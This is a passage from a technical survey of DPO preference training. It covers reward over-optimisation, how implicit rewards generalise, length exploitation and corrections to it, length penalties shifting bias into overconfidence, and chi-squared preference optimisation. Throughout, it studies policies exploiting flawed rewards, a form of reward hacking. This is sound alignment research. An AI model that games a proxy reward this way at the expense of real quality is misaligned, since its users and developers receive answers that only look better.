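The choice of curve would matter for extrapolation. Under the law, the whole gain is lost when d reaches 2.72 times its value at the peak, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Under a quadratic in d that starts from the same level, the gain is lost at twice the peak's d, or 4 times the KL divergence. Because such different curves fit equally well, the fit is also weak evidence that DPO degrades for the same reason as reinforcement learning. Many processes could produce a curve that rises and then falls.

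### Other models and other judges

One doubt about these results is that the Pythia models date from 2023 and are all small by current standards. Another is that people chose the preferred summaries in the training data, but GPT-4 decided the win rates. A falling win rate could therefore mean that the policy kept improving by people's standards while drifting away from GPT-4's. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B, a newer Google model, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and found the same trends, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

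In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the mismatch between labels and judge. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they used one gold model, a preference model with 11 billion parameters, both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the policies. They trained policies with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs, using the IPO loss. On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

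The labels and the judge agreed by design, and the prompts came from the training split, so neither a change of standards nor unfamiliar prompts caused the fall. IPO did well in the scaling study, but here it over-optimised on every dataset. The policies here were much smaller, which is consistent with the effect of model size.

Tang and colleagues also ran the same loss online, with the policy generating new responses throughout training. A separate proxy model, trained on the same relabelled pairs, labels the better of two responses. Online training reached a higher peak on every dataset and generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence. Performance still declined after the peak, so having a separate reward model didn't prevent over-optimisation.

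*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a more recent model, Llama 3.2 3B, trained on Reddit summaries for two passes through the data. A gold reward model supplied the labels and compared the policy's summaries with the preferred ones from the dataset. With β at 0.01, DPO reached its best win rate after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. Most of the variants meant to prevent this decline did the same.

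The hump thus appears in four families of models, with two kinds of judge and with losses other than DPO's. It is less certain how far this carries over to much larger models, because these policies had at most 6.9 billion parameters and the trend with size in the scaling study suggests that larger ones over-optimise less at a given β. None of these experiments used human judges to assess the policies' output at each stage.

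### Accuracy on recorded pairs

Researchers usually test a reward by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. If the implicit reward were human reward, one might expect policies with more accurate implicit rewards to write better responses.

In the scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. The DPO loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

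The running example shows how this can happen. The three policies give C probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.98. They have the same loss and accuracy on the comparisons of A and B, but their win rates against the reference model are 48.5, 57.7 and 68.7 per cent. Accuracy tests the implicit reward on recorded responses, whereas the win rate depends on what the policy writes now. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the energy matches human reward on the recorded responses, but little evidence that it does so on others.

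Chen and colleagues measured a different accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. In the terms used earlier, this tests the total energy, not the residual energy. Early in DPO training, this accuracy and the win rate rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, the accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

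They then trained variants of DPO that multiply the reference model's log-ratio in the loss by a number γ between 0 and 2. At γ = 1 the loss is DPO's, and at γ = 0 it no longer depends on the reference model. The accuracy and the win rate moved together more closely when γ was large. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the gap too far damages the model's pretrained ability to write well. The results are consistent with this but don't test it directly, since they could also come from a policy that still writes fluently but has moved towards the wrong responses.

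Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training, and used each policy as a classifier that chose whichever of two recorded responses had the higher implicit reward. The offline policies were 60 to 70 per cent accurate on the pairs they learned from. The online policies stayed slightly below 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

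The implicit rewards of the online policies did no better than chance on recorded pairs, which counts against the claim that the learned energy is human reward. If online training had reached its optimum, the implicit reward would reflect the preferences the policy was trained on and should beat chance on those pairs. The online policies were therefore probably far from that optimum, yet they still produced good responses. A policy can improve by making some good responses much more likely without ranking the others correctly. The formula that turns a policy into a reward still assigns a number to each of those other responses, but that number need not be meaningful.

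The proxy models in the same experiments were more accurate, at roughly 70 to 90 per cent on the training pairs. They had an advantage, though, because they took both responses as input together, while an implicit reward scores each response on its own. Their accuracy declined on the responses that the online policy generated later in training, which Tang and colleagues suggest is part of why online training over-optimises.

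### Implicit and explicit reward models

A fairer comparison is with a reward model that also scores one response at a time and is trained on the same data from the same starting model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using two Gemma models and a Mistral model, which ranged from 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

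On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90 per cent of experiments. The differences were modest: across the distribution shifts studied, the implicit reward was 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent less accurate at worst.

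Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately with the smaller Gemma model. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. The second test is more relevant to over-optimisation, because a policy that has moved away from its reference model also gives unfamiliar responses to familiar prompts.

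A further experiment used an iterative form of DPO to test whether the difference affects the policy. After ordinary DPO, the model wrote responses to new prompts. These were labelled preferred or rejected according to a reward, and the model was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Reward used to choose pairs | Before training (%) | After DPO (%) | First round (%) | Second round (%) |
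|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The implicit reward still improved on ordinary DPO, so it holds some information about responses outside the original data. Its gain was less than a third of the explicit reward's. The experiment used one small model and one benchmark, but it tested the reward in actual use, not just on a fixed list of pairs.

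Razin and colleagues found a larger gap and looked for its cause. The average accuracies from their comparison of six models, described earlier, are given below. For models trained on UltraFeedback, "reworded" means responses that keep the meaning of familiar ones but use other words or another language. For models trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions, it means a different set of mathematics pairs.

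| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward trails the explicit one by more than ten points on UltraFeedback's own test set, which contradicts the tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. The two teams used different models and settings, and Lin and colleagues averaged over three training datasets, so the size of the gap probably depends on such choices. Razin and colleagues point out that even a test set from the same source contains new wordings of familiar kinds of answer, which would explain why the implicit reward can fall behind there too. In the fifth row,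 the implicit reward's accuracy dropped from near perfect to chance on other mathematics problems, while the explicit reward's accuracy did not drop at all.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree, which were always preferred, and four that disagree. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got about 2 per cent right. Random guessing would have got half right, so the implicit rewards had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

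The cancellation that left C's logit unchanged in the running example is part of the explanation. Suppose that every response is a single token and that training changes only the unembeddings. The policy's averages cancel, so a DPO step changes only the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appear in the data therefore have equal implicit rewards throughout training, and Razin and colleagues prove that the accuracy on such tokens stays at exactly 50 per cent. With an explicit reward model, raising the score of "Sure" also raises the score of "Yes" if the two have similar internal representations.

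The implicit reward can rank longer responses less accurately than chance, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others. Razin and colleagues calculate how a training step changes the reward of a new response by pairing each position in the training response with each position in the new one. When the texts before the two positions have similar representations, the sign of the effect depends on the tokens at those positions. Suppose that two synonyms each have a probability of 0.4 at both positions, and many other tokens share the remaining 0.2. If the preferred response contains one synonym and the new response uses the same word at a matching position, the new response's reward rises by an amount proportional to 0.52. If the new response uses the other synonym, its reward falls by an amount proportional to 0.48. The rejected response has the opposite effect,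 so synonyms of its words gain reward. The sum of these effects over a response can reverse the ranking of a paraphrased pair.

The derivation holds the internal representations fixed, unlike real training, but experiments that trained every parameter matched its predictions. Razin and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the gap. One was that explicit reward models benefit from using only the representation of the finished response, so they trained some that also used the representations of all the partial responses. The other was that the reference model distorts the implicit reward, so they trained implicit rewards without one. Neither explanation accounted for the gap. The weakness therefore comes from using log-probabilities as the reward, and a better reference model wouldn't remove it.

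If the implicit reward is read as an energy function, DPO learns an energy over strings of tokens, while human preferences depend mostly on what the strings mean. The energy can match human preferences on every recorded pair but differ from them when an answer is rephrased. This doesn't show that an explicit reward matches human preferences, since policies trained against explicit rewards also over-optimise. Razin and colleagues leave to later work why the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback.

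## Length exploitation

Models trained with DPO tend to write long answers. Some of this length is justified, since people often choose the fuller of two responses. Length exploitation is the additional growth that people's choices don't justify and that brings no matching gain in quality. Length offers a check on DPO that needs no judge or second reward model, because anyone can measure it by counting tokens.

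### Answers twice as long as the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study length exploitation in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. In both datasets the preferred responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers to held-out prompts were about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them longer.

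But a small length gap in the data can justify a much larger one in the policy. Suppose each extra token adds a small amount c to the reward, the reference model's answers have normally distributed lengths with variance s², and each recorded pair contains two of these answers. The preferred answers are then longer than the rejected ones by about c × s² on average. The best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(c|y|/β), where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens. This raises the average length by c × s²/β, which is the gap in the data divided by β. At β = 0.1, the gap of 2.7 tokens in the summaries becomes 27 extra tokens, and the gap of 3.9 in the dialogues becomes 39.

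So the lengthening alone doesn't show that DPO fitted the comparisons badly. The assumption that every extra token is worth the same is doubtful, because a reader who prefers a 40-token summary to a 35-token one may not want one of 65 tokens, and few of the recorded summaries are that long.

### The reward on the policy's own answers

Park and colleagues also computed the implicit reward for the recorded responses and for the trained policy's own answers. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the recorded responses, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variance on the policy's answers.

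This points to a fault outside the compared responses. The implicit reward did not overweight length on the recorded pairs, but the long answers had high rewards outside those pairs, where no comparison could correct them. Park and colleagues were surprised to see DPO fail in the same way as explicit reward models, because DPO scores no new answers during training.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because part of it would appear in any policy that differs from the reference model. Suppose that the reference model chooses between two synonyms at every position with equal probability, and that training raises the share of one of them to 70 per cent but leaves the lengths of the answers unchanged. Each token in the policy's answers then has an average log-ratio of 0.082, so longer answers tend to have a higher total. Length explains about 75 per cent of the variance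 in the implicit reward if the answers vary in length as much as the preferred dialogue responses do, and about 19 per cent if they vary as much as the preferred summaries do.

The lengths of the policy's answers are firmer evidence. The policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(implicit reward/β). The policy therefore writes answers of a given length more often than the reference model exactly when this factor, averaged over the reference model's answers of that length, exceeds 1. If the policy writes far more long answers, the average for long answers must be high. A few answers with very high rewards can make it high, and a sample of recorded responses can easily miss them.

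The correlation between length and implicit reward does harm if developers use the reward to label new data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-trained model write several answers to each prompt, then paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The higher-reward answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. When the team subtracted 0.023 from the reward for each character, the preferred answers were instead 21 characters shorter on average. Training on these corrected pairs, mixed with some of the original ones, raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 8 points for both models they tried.

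In their scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio on length for three sizes of Pythia. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more under a tighter KL budget at every size. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on simple features of the data, such as length.

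In the synonym example, if training raises the share of one synonym to only 60 per cent, length explains 41 per cent of the variance instead of 75, so the automatic part of the correlation grows with the KL divergence. The smallest Pythia moved furthest from its reference model at a given β, which may partly explain its higher figure. But the automatic part would make length matter less under tight KL budgets, and length matters more, so this finding supports their hypothesis better than the smallest model's higher figure does.

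### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge the policy a price α for every token. The objective becomes

E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The derivation of DPO carries over with r − α|y| in place of r, so the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward and letting Z(x) cancel within each pair, as before, gives the loss

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + α|y_w| − α|y_l|).

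The new terms change each pair's weight in the gradient. With α at 0.01 and equal implicit rewards, the weight is 0.38 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

Regrouping the formula for the best policy shows what the penalty does to the energy:

π*(y|x) = [π_ref(y|x) exp(−α|y|/β)] exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

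The reward enters exactly as it does in DPO, but the expression in square brackets replaces the reference model. The length-penalised loss is therefore ordinary DPO with a base distribution that gives short answers more weight than the reference model does. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, each extra token multiplies an answer's weight by 0.905, so 100 extra tokens divide it by about 22,000. The same α has a stronger effect when β is smaller.

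In the running example, let A again be one token long and B and C two tokens each, with β at 1 and α at 0.693. The new base gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the best policy's probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average length falls from 1.75 to 1.6 tokens, but the average true reward falls from 0.866 to 0.693 because the longer responses in this example have higher true rewards.

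The penalty changes the policy that developers aim for, but it doesn't correct the estimate of people's reward. In the example, adding α|y| back to the implicit rewards restores the original gaps of 0.693 between A, B and C. The new policy is the right one only if people overvalue each token by about α.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) learn the size of the correction from the votes. Their loss has the same form, but the added term contains a trainable bias for each annotator towards responses with some declared attribute. They prove that the votes determine how annotators' biases differ but not how much bias they share. If all annotators favour long answers equally, the votes are the same whether this is a bias or longer answers really are better, so someone has to decide which it is.

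By default, Ferrara and colleagues start training with every bias at zero and the policy equal to the reference model. The bias terms then absorb the shared preference, which keeps the policy's rate of long answers near the reference model's. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, this removed about half of DPO's lengthening, with no higher KL divergence and no loss in judged quality.

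### What the penalty changed

With the length penalty, Park and colleagues' models wrote answers only slightly longer than those of the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 compared the answers with the datasets' preferred responses. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogues and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

The benefit is clearer when comparing models whose answers are equally long. Penalised models with a small β wrote answers as long as those of unpenalised models with β at 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20 per cent higher on dialogues and nearly 15 per cent higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model. Length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated overall, so a policy can move far from the reference model without its answers getting much longer.

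The penalty also changed the course of training on the dialogues. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within a tenth of the first pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. The penalised model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO's early peak probably comes from length exploitation and a judge biased towards length.

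Length is not the only direction in which DPO over-optimises, because penalising length does not remove over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tested the penalty on the summaries with Pythia 2.8B and a range of KL budgets, and the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalised models did better after a correction for length, but at low KL divergence they did worse than the ordinary ones, and the penalty may even have made over-optimisation more severe.

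### More tokens, more terms

Another explanation for the lengthening, which doesn't involve unseen responses, is that the implicit reward is a sum of token terms, so a longer response has more terms in both its reward and its gradient. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward gap when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter.

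Length can raise or lower the sum, depending on the sign of the terms. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05, the log-ratios are 10 and 5, so the longer response has the higher one. If training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05, as can happen when both responses lose probability, the log-ratios are −10 and −5, and the shorter response scores higher. An overestimated gap also reduces the pair's weight in the gradient, which partly offsets the larger number of terms.

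Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different argument. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the slope is steeper for the less likely response, which is usually the longer one. But training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. Differentiating with respect to log-probabilities instead multiplies each slope by that response's probability, which makes the two slopes equal in size, as in DPO's gradient. The remaining effect of length is that a longer response's log-probability is a sum of more token terms.

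Lu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model, on each set and on the full data, using both DPO and their own variant, SamPO. SamPO randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both rewards have the same number of terms. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The model scored 49.7 before this training.

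| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO damaged the model when it was trained on the second set, where the preferred responses were shorter. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 37 to 6. SamPO largely prevented this damage, so the number of terms matters. Lu and colleagues describe the second set as free of the length signal, but length still predicts every verdict in it because the shorter response is always preferred. DPO may therefore have taught the model to write too little.

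### Three corrections to the sum

Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, keeps all the tokens but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter response. It raises the probability of each of these tokens to a power α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the length penalty). At α = 1 the method is the same as DPO, and at α = 0 the extra tokens don't count.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

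r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x).

Meng and colleagues also require the preferred response to win by a margin. Dividing by length is essential because their method has no reference model. Without the division, a long response starts with a lower total log-probability than a short one, and training has to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to put it ahead. DPO avoids this because its log-ratios start at zero whatever the length. When they removed the division, their Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent.

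Liu and colleagues compared all these methods in six settings. The table gives length-corrected win rates and average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Llama 3 8B, one that the team fine-tuned from the base model and one that Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

| Method | Win rate, base (%) | Tokens, base | Win rate, instruct (%) | Tokens, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 167 | 38.3 | 326 |
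| DPO | 12.6 | 235 | 40.2 | 393 |
| Length penalty | 12.2 | 155 | 41.1 | 318 |
| SimPO | 10.0 | 194 | 39.1 | 374 |
| SamPO | 14.6 | 200 | 40.8 | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8 | 144 | 44.0 | 308 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six settings, with answers 8 to 38 per cent shorter than DPO's. The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α but kept DPO's β at 0.1. Among the instruction-tuned models, the best α was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B. Llama 2 13B, the weakest of the three, needed the largest discount, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' finding about small models. No model did best at α = 0, so the extra text contains some information about what people want.

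Liu and colleagues attribute verbosity mainly to long preferred responses, but in their own ablation the rejected responses contributed just as much. Discounting only the preferred responses shortened Llama 3's answers by 41 tokens, discounting only the rejected ones shortened them by 42, and discounting both shortened them by 85.

SimPO's results vary from study to study. Meng and colleagues measured length-corrected win rates 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's in four settings, but Liu and colleagues found that SimPO did worse than DPO with both versions of Llama 3. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the dialogues, its answers averaged only 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!". Meng and colleagues stress that tuning is crucial for every method they compared, and differences in tuning may explain much of the disagreement.

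SamPO doesn't always shorten answers either. Lu and colleagues' SamPO model averaged 113 tokens on the dialogues, compared with 250 for DPO, but 70 on the summaries, compared with 54 for DPO. It had a higher win rate than DPO on both.

### Which corrections keep the energy

With the length penalty, the implicit reward can still be read as an energy function, but the base distribution changes. The energy reading also holds for Ferrara and colleagues' method, because the bias terms stay outside the policy and the partition function still cancels.

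In SamPO and LD-DPO, a response's reward depends on the length of the response it is compared with. Suppose a 200-token response has a total log-ratio of 4 and β is 1. SamPO gives it an average reward of 2 when the other response has 100 tokens, because only half of the 200 tokens count, and a reward of 4 when the other response has 300. LD-DPO's discount depends on the other response's length in the same way. An energy function gives each response the same value in every comparison, so neither loss fits an energy function to people's preferences. The trained policy still has a residual energy, as every policy does, but that energy is no longer the reward in the loss.

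Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that part of SimPO's loss follows from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy under this objective is proportional to exp(r/β), which is an ordinary energy-based model with no base distribution. The derivation doesn't cover SimPO's margin or its division by length, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions.

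Dividing by length breaks the link between reward and energy. Inverting SimPO's formula gives π_θ(y|x) = exp(|y| r(x, y)/β), so the temperature, β/|y|, depends on the response's length. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the probabilities of long responses by a larger factor than those of short ones, and the partition function no longer cancels between responses of different lengths. For example, two responses of 10 and 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token have equal SimPO rewards, but the shorter one is about 22,000 times more likely.

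Losing the energy interpretation doesn't make a method worse. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LD-DPO did better than the length penalty, although only the length penalty keeps that interpretation.

### Judges that favour length

Most of these win rates come from language models, which are themselves biased towards long answers. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers.

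AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. This rate comes from a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length as an input, and it estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard had no such correction when Meng and colleagues used it, and this could affect how methods ranked. With an instruction-tuned Mistral model, CPO, a method whose answers were about 50 per cent longer than SimPO's, beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6 to 21.0 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, with the length correction, SimPO beat CPO by 32.1 to 23.8 per cent.

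The correction removes the judge's average preference for length, but it can't show whether a reader would have found the extra text useful. Lu and colleagues studied a similar question by having thirty annotators mark answers as acceptable or incorrect, a scale on which padding should do little to improve the result. The annotators accepted 70.0 per cent of the answers from a fine-tuned model based on Qwen1.5 72B, 72.0 per cent after DPO and 78.2 per cent after SamPO.

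A judge biased towards length should increasingly favour a policy whose answers keep getting longer. If the policy's win rate still falls during over-optimisation, the fall probably understates the loss of quality.

### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

Corrections for length can go too far. Developers have trained several recent reward models on data meant to remove the preference for long answers. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), some of these models penalise verbosity so strongly that they score concise wrong answers above correct ones.

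Correcting for one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
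| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. The same training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was the cause. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

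The changed base distribution shows how this can happen in DPO. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 40 per cent of the time and adds 20 tokens of caveats the other 60 per cent. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the penalty multiplies the weight of the answers with caveats by exp(−2), or 0.135. If people like both kinds of answer equally, the best policy gives the plain answer 83 per cent of the time. Although the penalty has no term for confidence, it favours any trait that goes with brevity in the reference model.

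Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction succeeded, went too far or shifted the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response is known. Their proof produces each of these outcomes by changing only the reference model, while the data, the rewards and the correction stay the same. Distinguishing the outcomes requires measuring the true quality of the policy's own answers and other features that might have changed. The theory also covers DPO, but the experiment used an explicit reward model.

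Ferrara and colleagues found a related problem in DPO when they gave simulated annotators two biases at once. If they declared only one bias to the method, the other remained in the policy, and so did part of the declared one.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training, including Park and colleagues' length penalty. None of the studies reported the measurements needed to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another, and none measured confidence in the policy's own answers.

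## Ways to limit over-optimisation, and what they show about its cause

Unlike length corrections, which address one direction of drift, other methods try to stop a policy from drifting in any direction. Each changes the part of DPO that the method's inventors think causes the drift, so its results also test their explanation.

### A steeper penalty

The KL divergence grows slowly when a policy favours responses that are rare under the reference model. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a KL divergence of only 13.8. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the KL penalty too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

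They use a coverage coefficient instead, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is 1 for the reference model, 1.375 for the best policy in the running example and one million for the policy that always gives the rare response. Apart from a constant, it is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model. It also limits the error in a learned reward. If the typical error on the reference model's responses is ε, the average error on another policy's responses is at most ε times the square root of that policy's coefficient. This limit is 1,000ε for the policy that always gives the rare response.

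Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes the link between policy and reward. With z for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO's implicit reward is β log z and χPO's is β(z + log z). The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β[z_w + log z_w] − β[z_l + log z_l]),

with the gap clipped at twice the largest possible reward. The new term comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues keep because the derivation needs every response to have some probability.

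The extra term matters most when the preferred response gains probability. If β is 0.05 and the rejected response's probability stays the same, DPO has to raise the preferred response's log-ratio to about 60 to predict a 95 per cent preference. χPO has to raise it only to about 4, which makes the response about 56 times more likely.

The new link also restores part of the negative phase that cancels in DPO, because the coefficients on the two log-likelihood gradients, which are proportional to 1 + z_w and 1 + z_l, no longer match. If the preferred response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, these values are 3 and 1.5, and the difference raises the energy of responses sampled from the current policy. This effect disappears when both probability ratios, z_w and z_l, are close to zero, as they are after a large fall in both probabilities.

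The best policy is no longer an exponential-family energy model, in which the log-ratio is a linear function of the reward. It is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) W(exp((r(x, y) − c(x))/β)),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w exp(w), and c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In DPO the corresponding constant can move outside the exponential and become 1/Z(x), but here it has to stay inside W. For high rewards, W(exp(u)) grows roughly in proportion to u. With a reward range of 1 and β at 0.1, a response can become only about 11 times likelier than under the reference model, up to a constant factor, instead of up to 22,000 times.

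In the running example, with β at 1, the best policy under χPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.370, 0.267 and 0.363. The policy still has a residual energy, which is 0.301, −0.065 and −0.373 for the three responses. These values rank the responses as the rewards do, but the gaps between them are 0.366 and 0.308, while the rewards are evenly spaced. Multiplying the energy by −β therefore no longer recovers the reward.

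### Covering one good policy

A method that simply maximises an estimated reward may end at any policy the network can represent, including one whose responses the data barely cover, so a guarantee for such a method has to assume that the data cover all these policies. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that guarantees for DPO need this assumption.

χPO avoids the assumption because its penalty grows faster than the possible error. If a policy's coefficient is C, the reward may overrate it by ε√C, while the penalty is about βC. The difference never exceeds ε²/(4β), however large C is. The learned policy's own coefficient therefore drops out of the bound, leaving only that of the policy used for comparison. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO falls short of that policy by at most an amount proportional to the square root of C/n. If the data cover one good policy well, χPO should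 do nearly as well as that policy.

The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that the network can represent the best policy and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences in general. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem shows how the shortfall shrinks with more data but gives no useful estimate of its size.

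Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. In the version below, the dataset has 100 comparisons and β is 0.1. The learner is given that one of two rare responses is excellent and the other is worthless, but not which is which. There is about a 13 per cent chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the learner may pick the wrong one.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | χPO |
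|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Excellent | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worthless | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Poor | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

DPO and χPO rely on the same wrong reward. DPO's average true reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255, while χPO's is 0.47. Raising β increases DPO's average, but only to about 0.42. DPO also makes both recorded responses, the safe one and the poor one, less likely. The over-optimisation here is caused by a wrong guess about an unseen response.

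χPO limits the damage from such an error without correcting it. Its loss still depends only on recorded pairs, so if people compare only A and B in the running example, it leaves C's probability as free as DPO does. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the reference model supplies the data, so that C turns up sooner or later.

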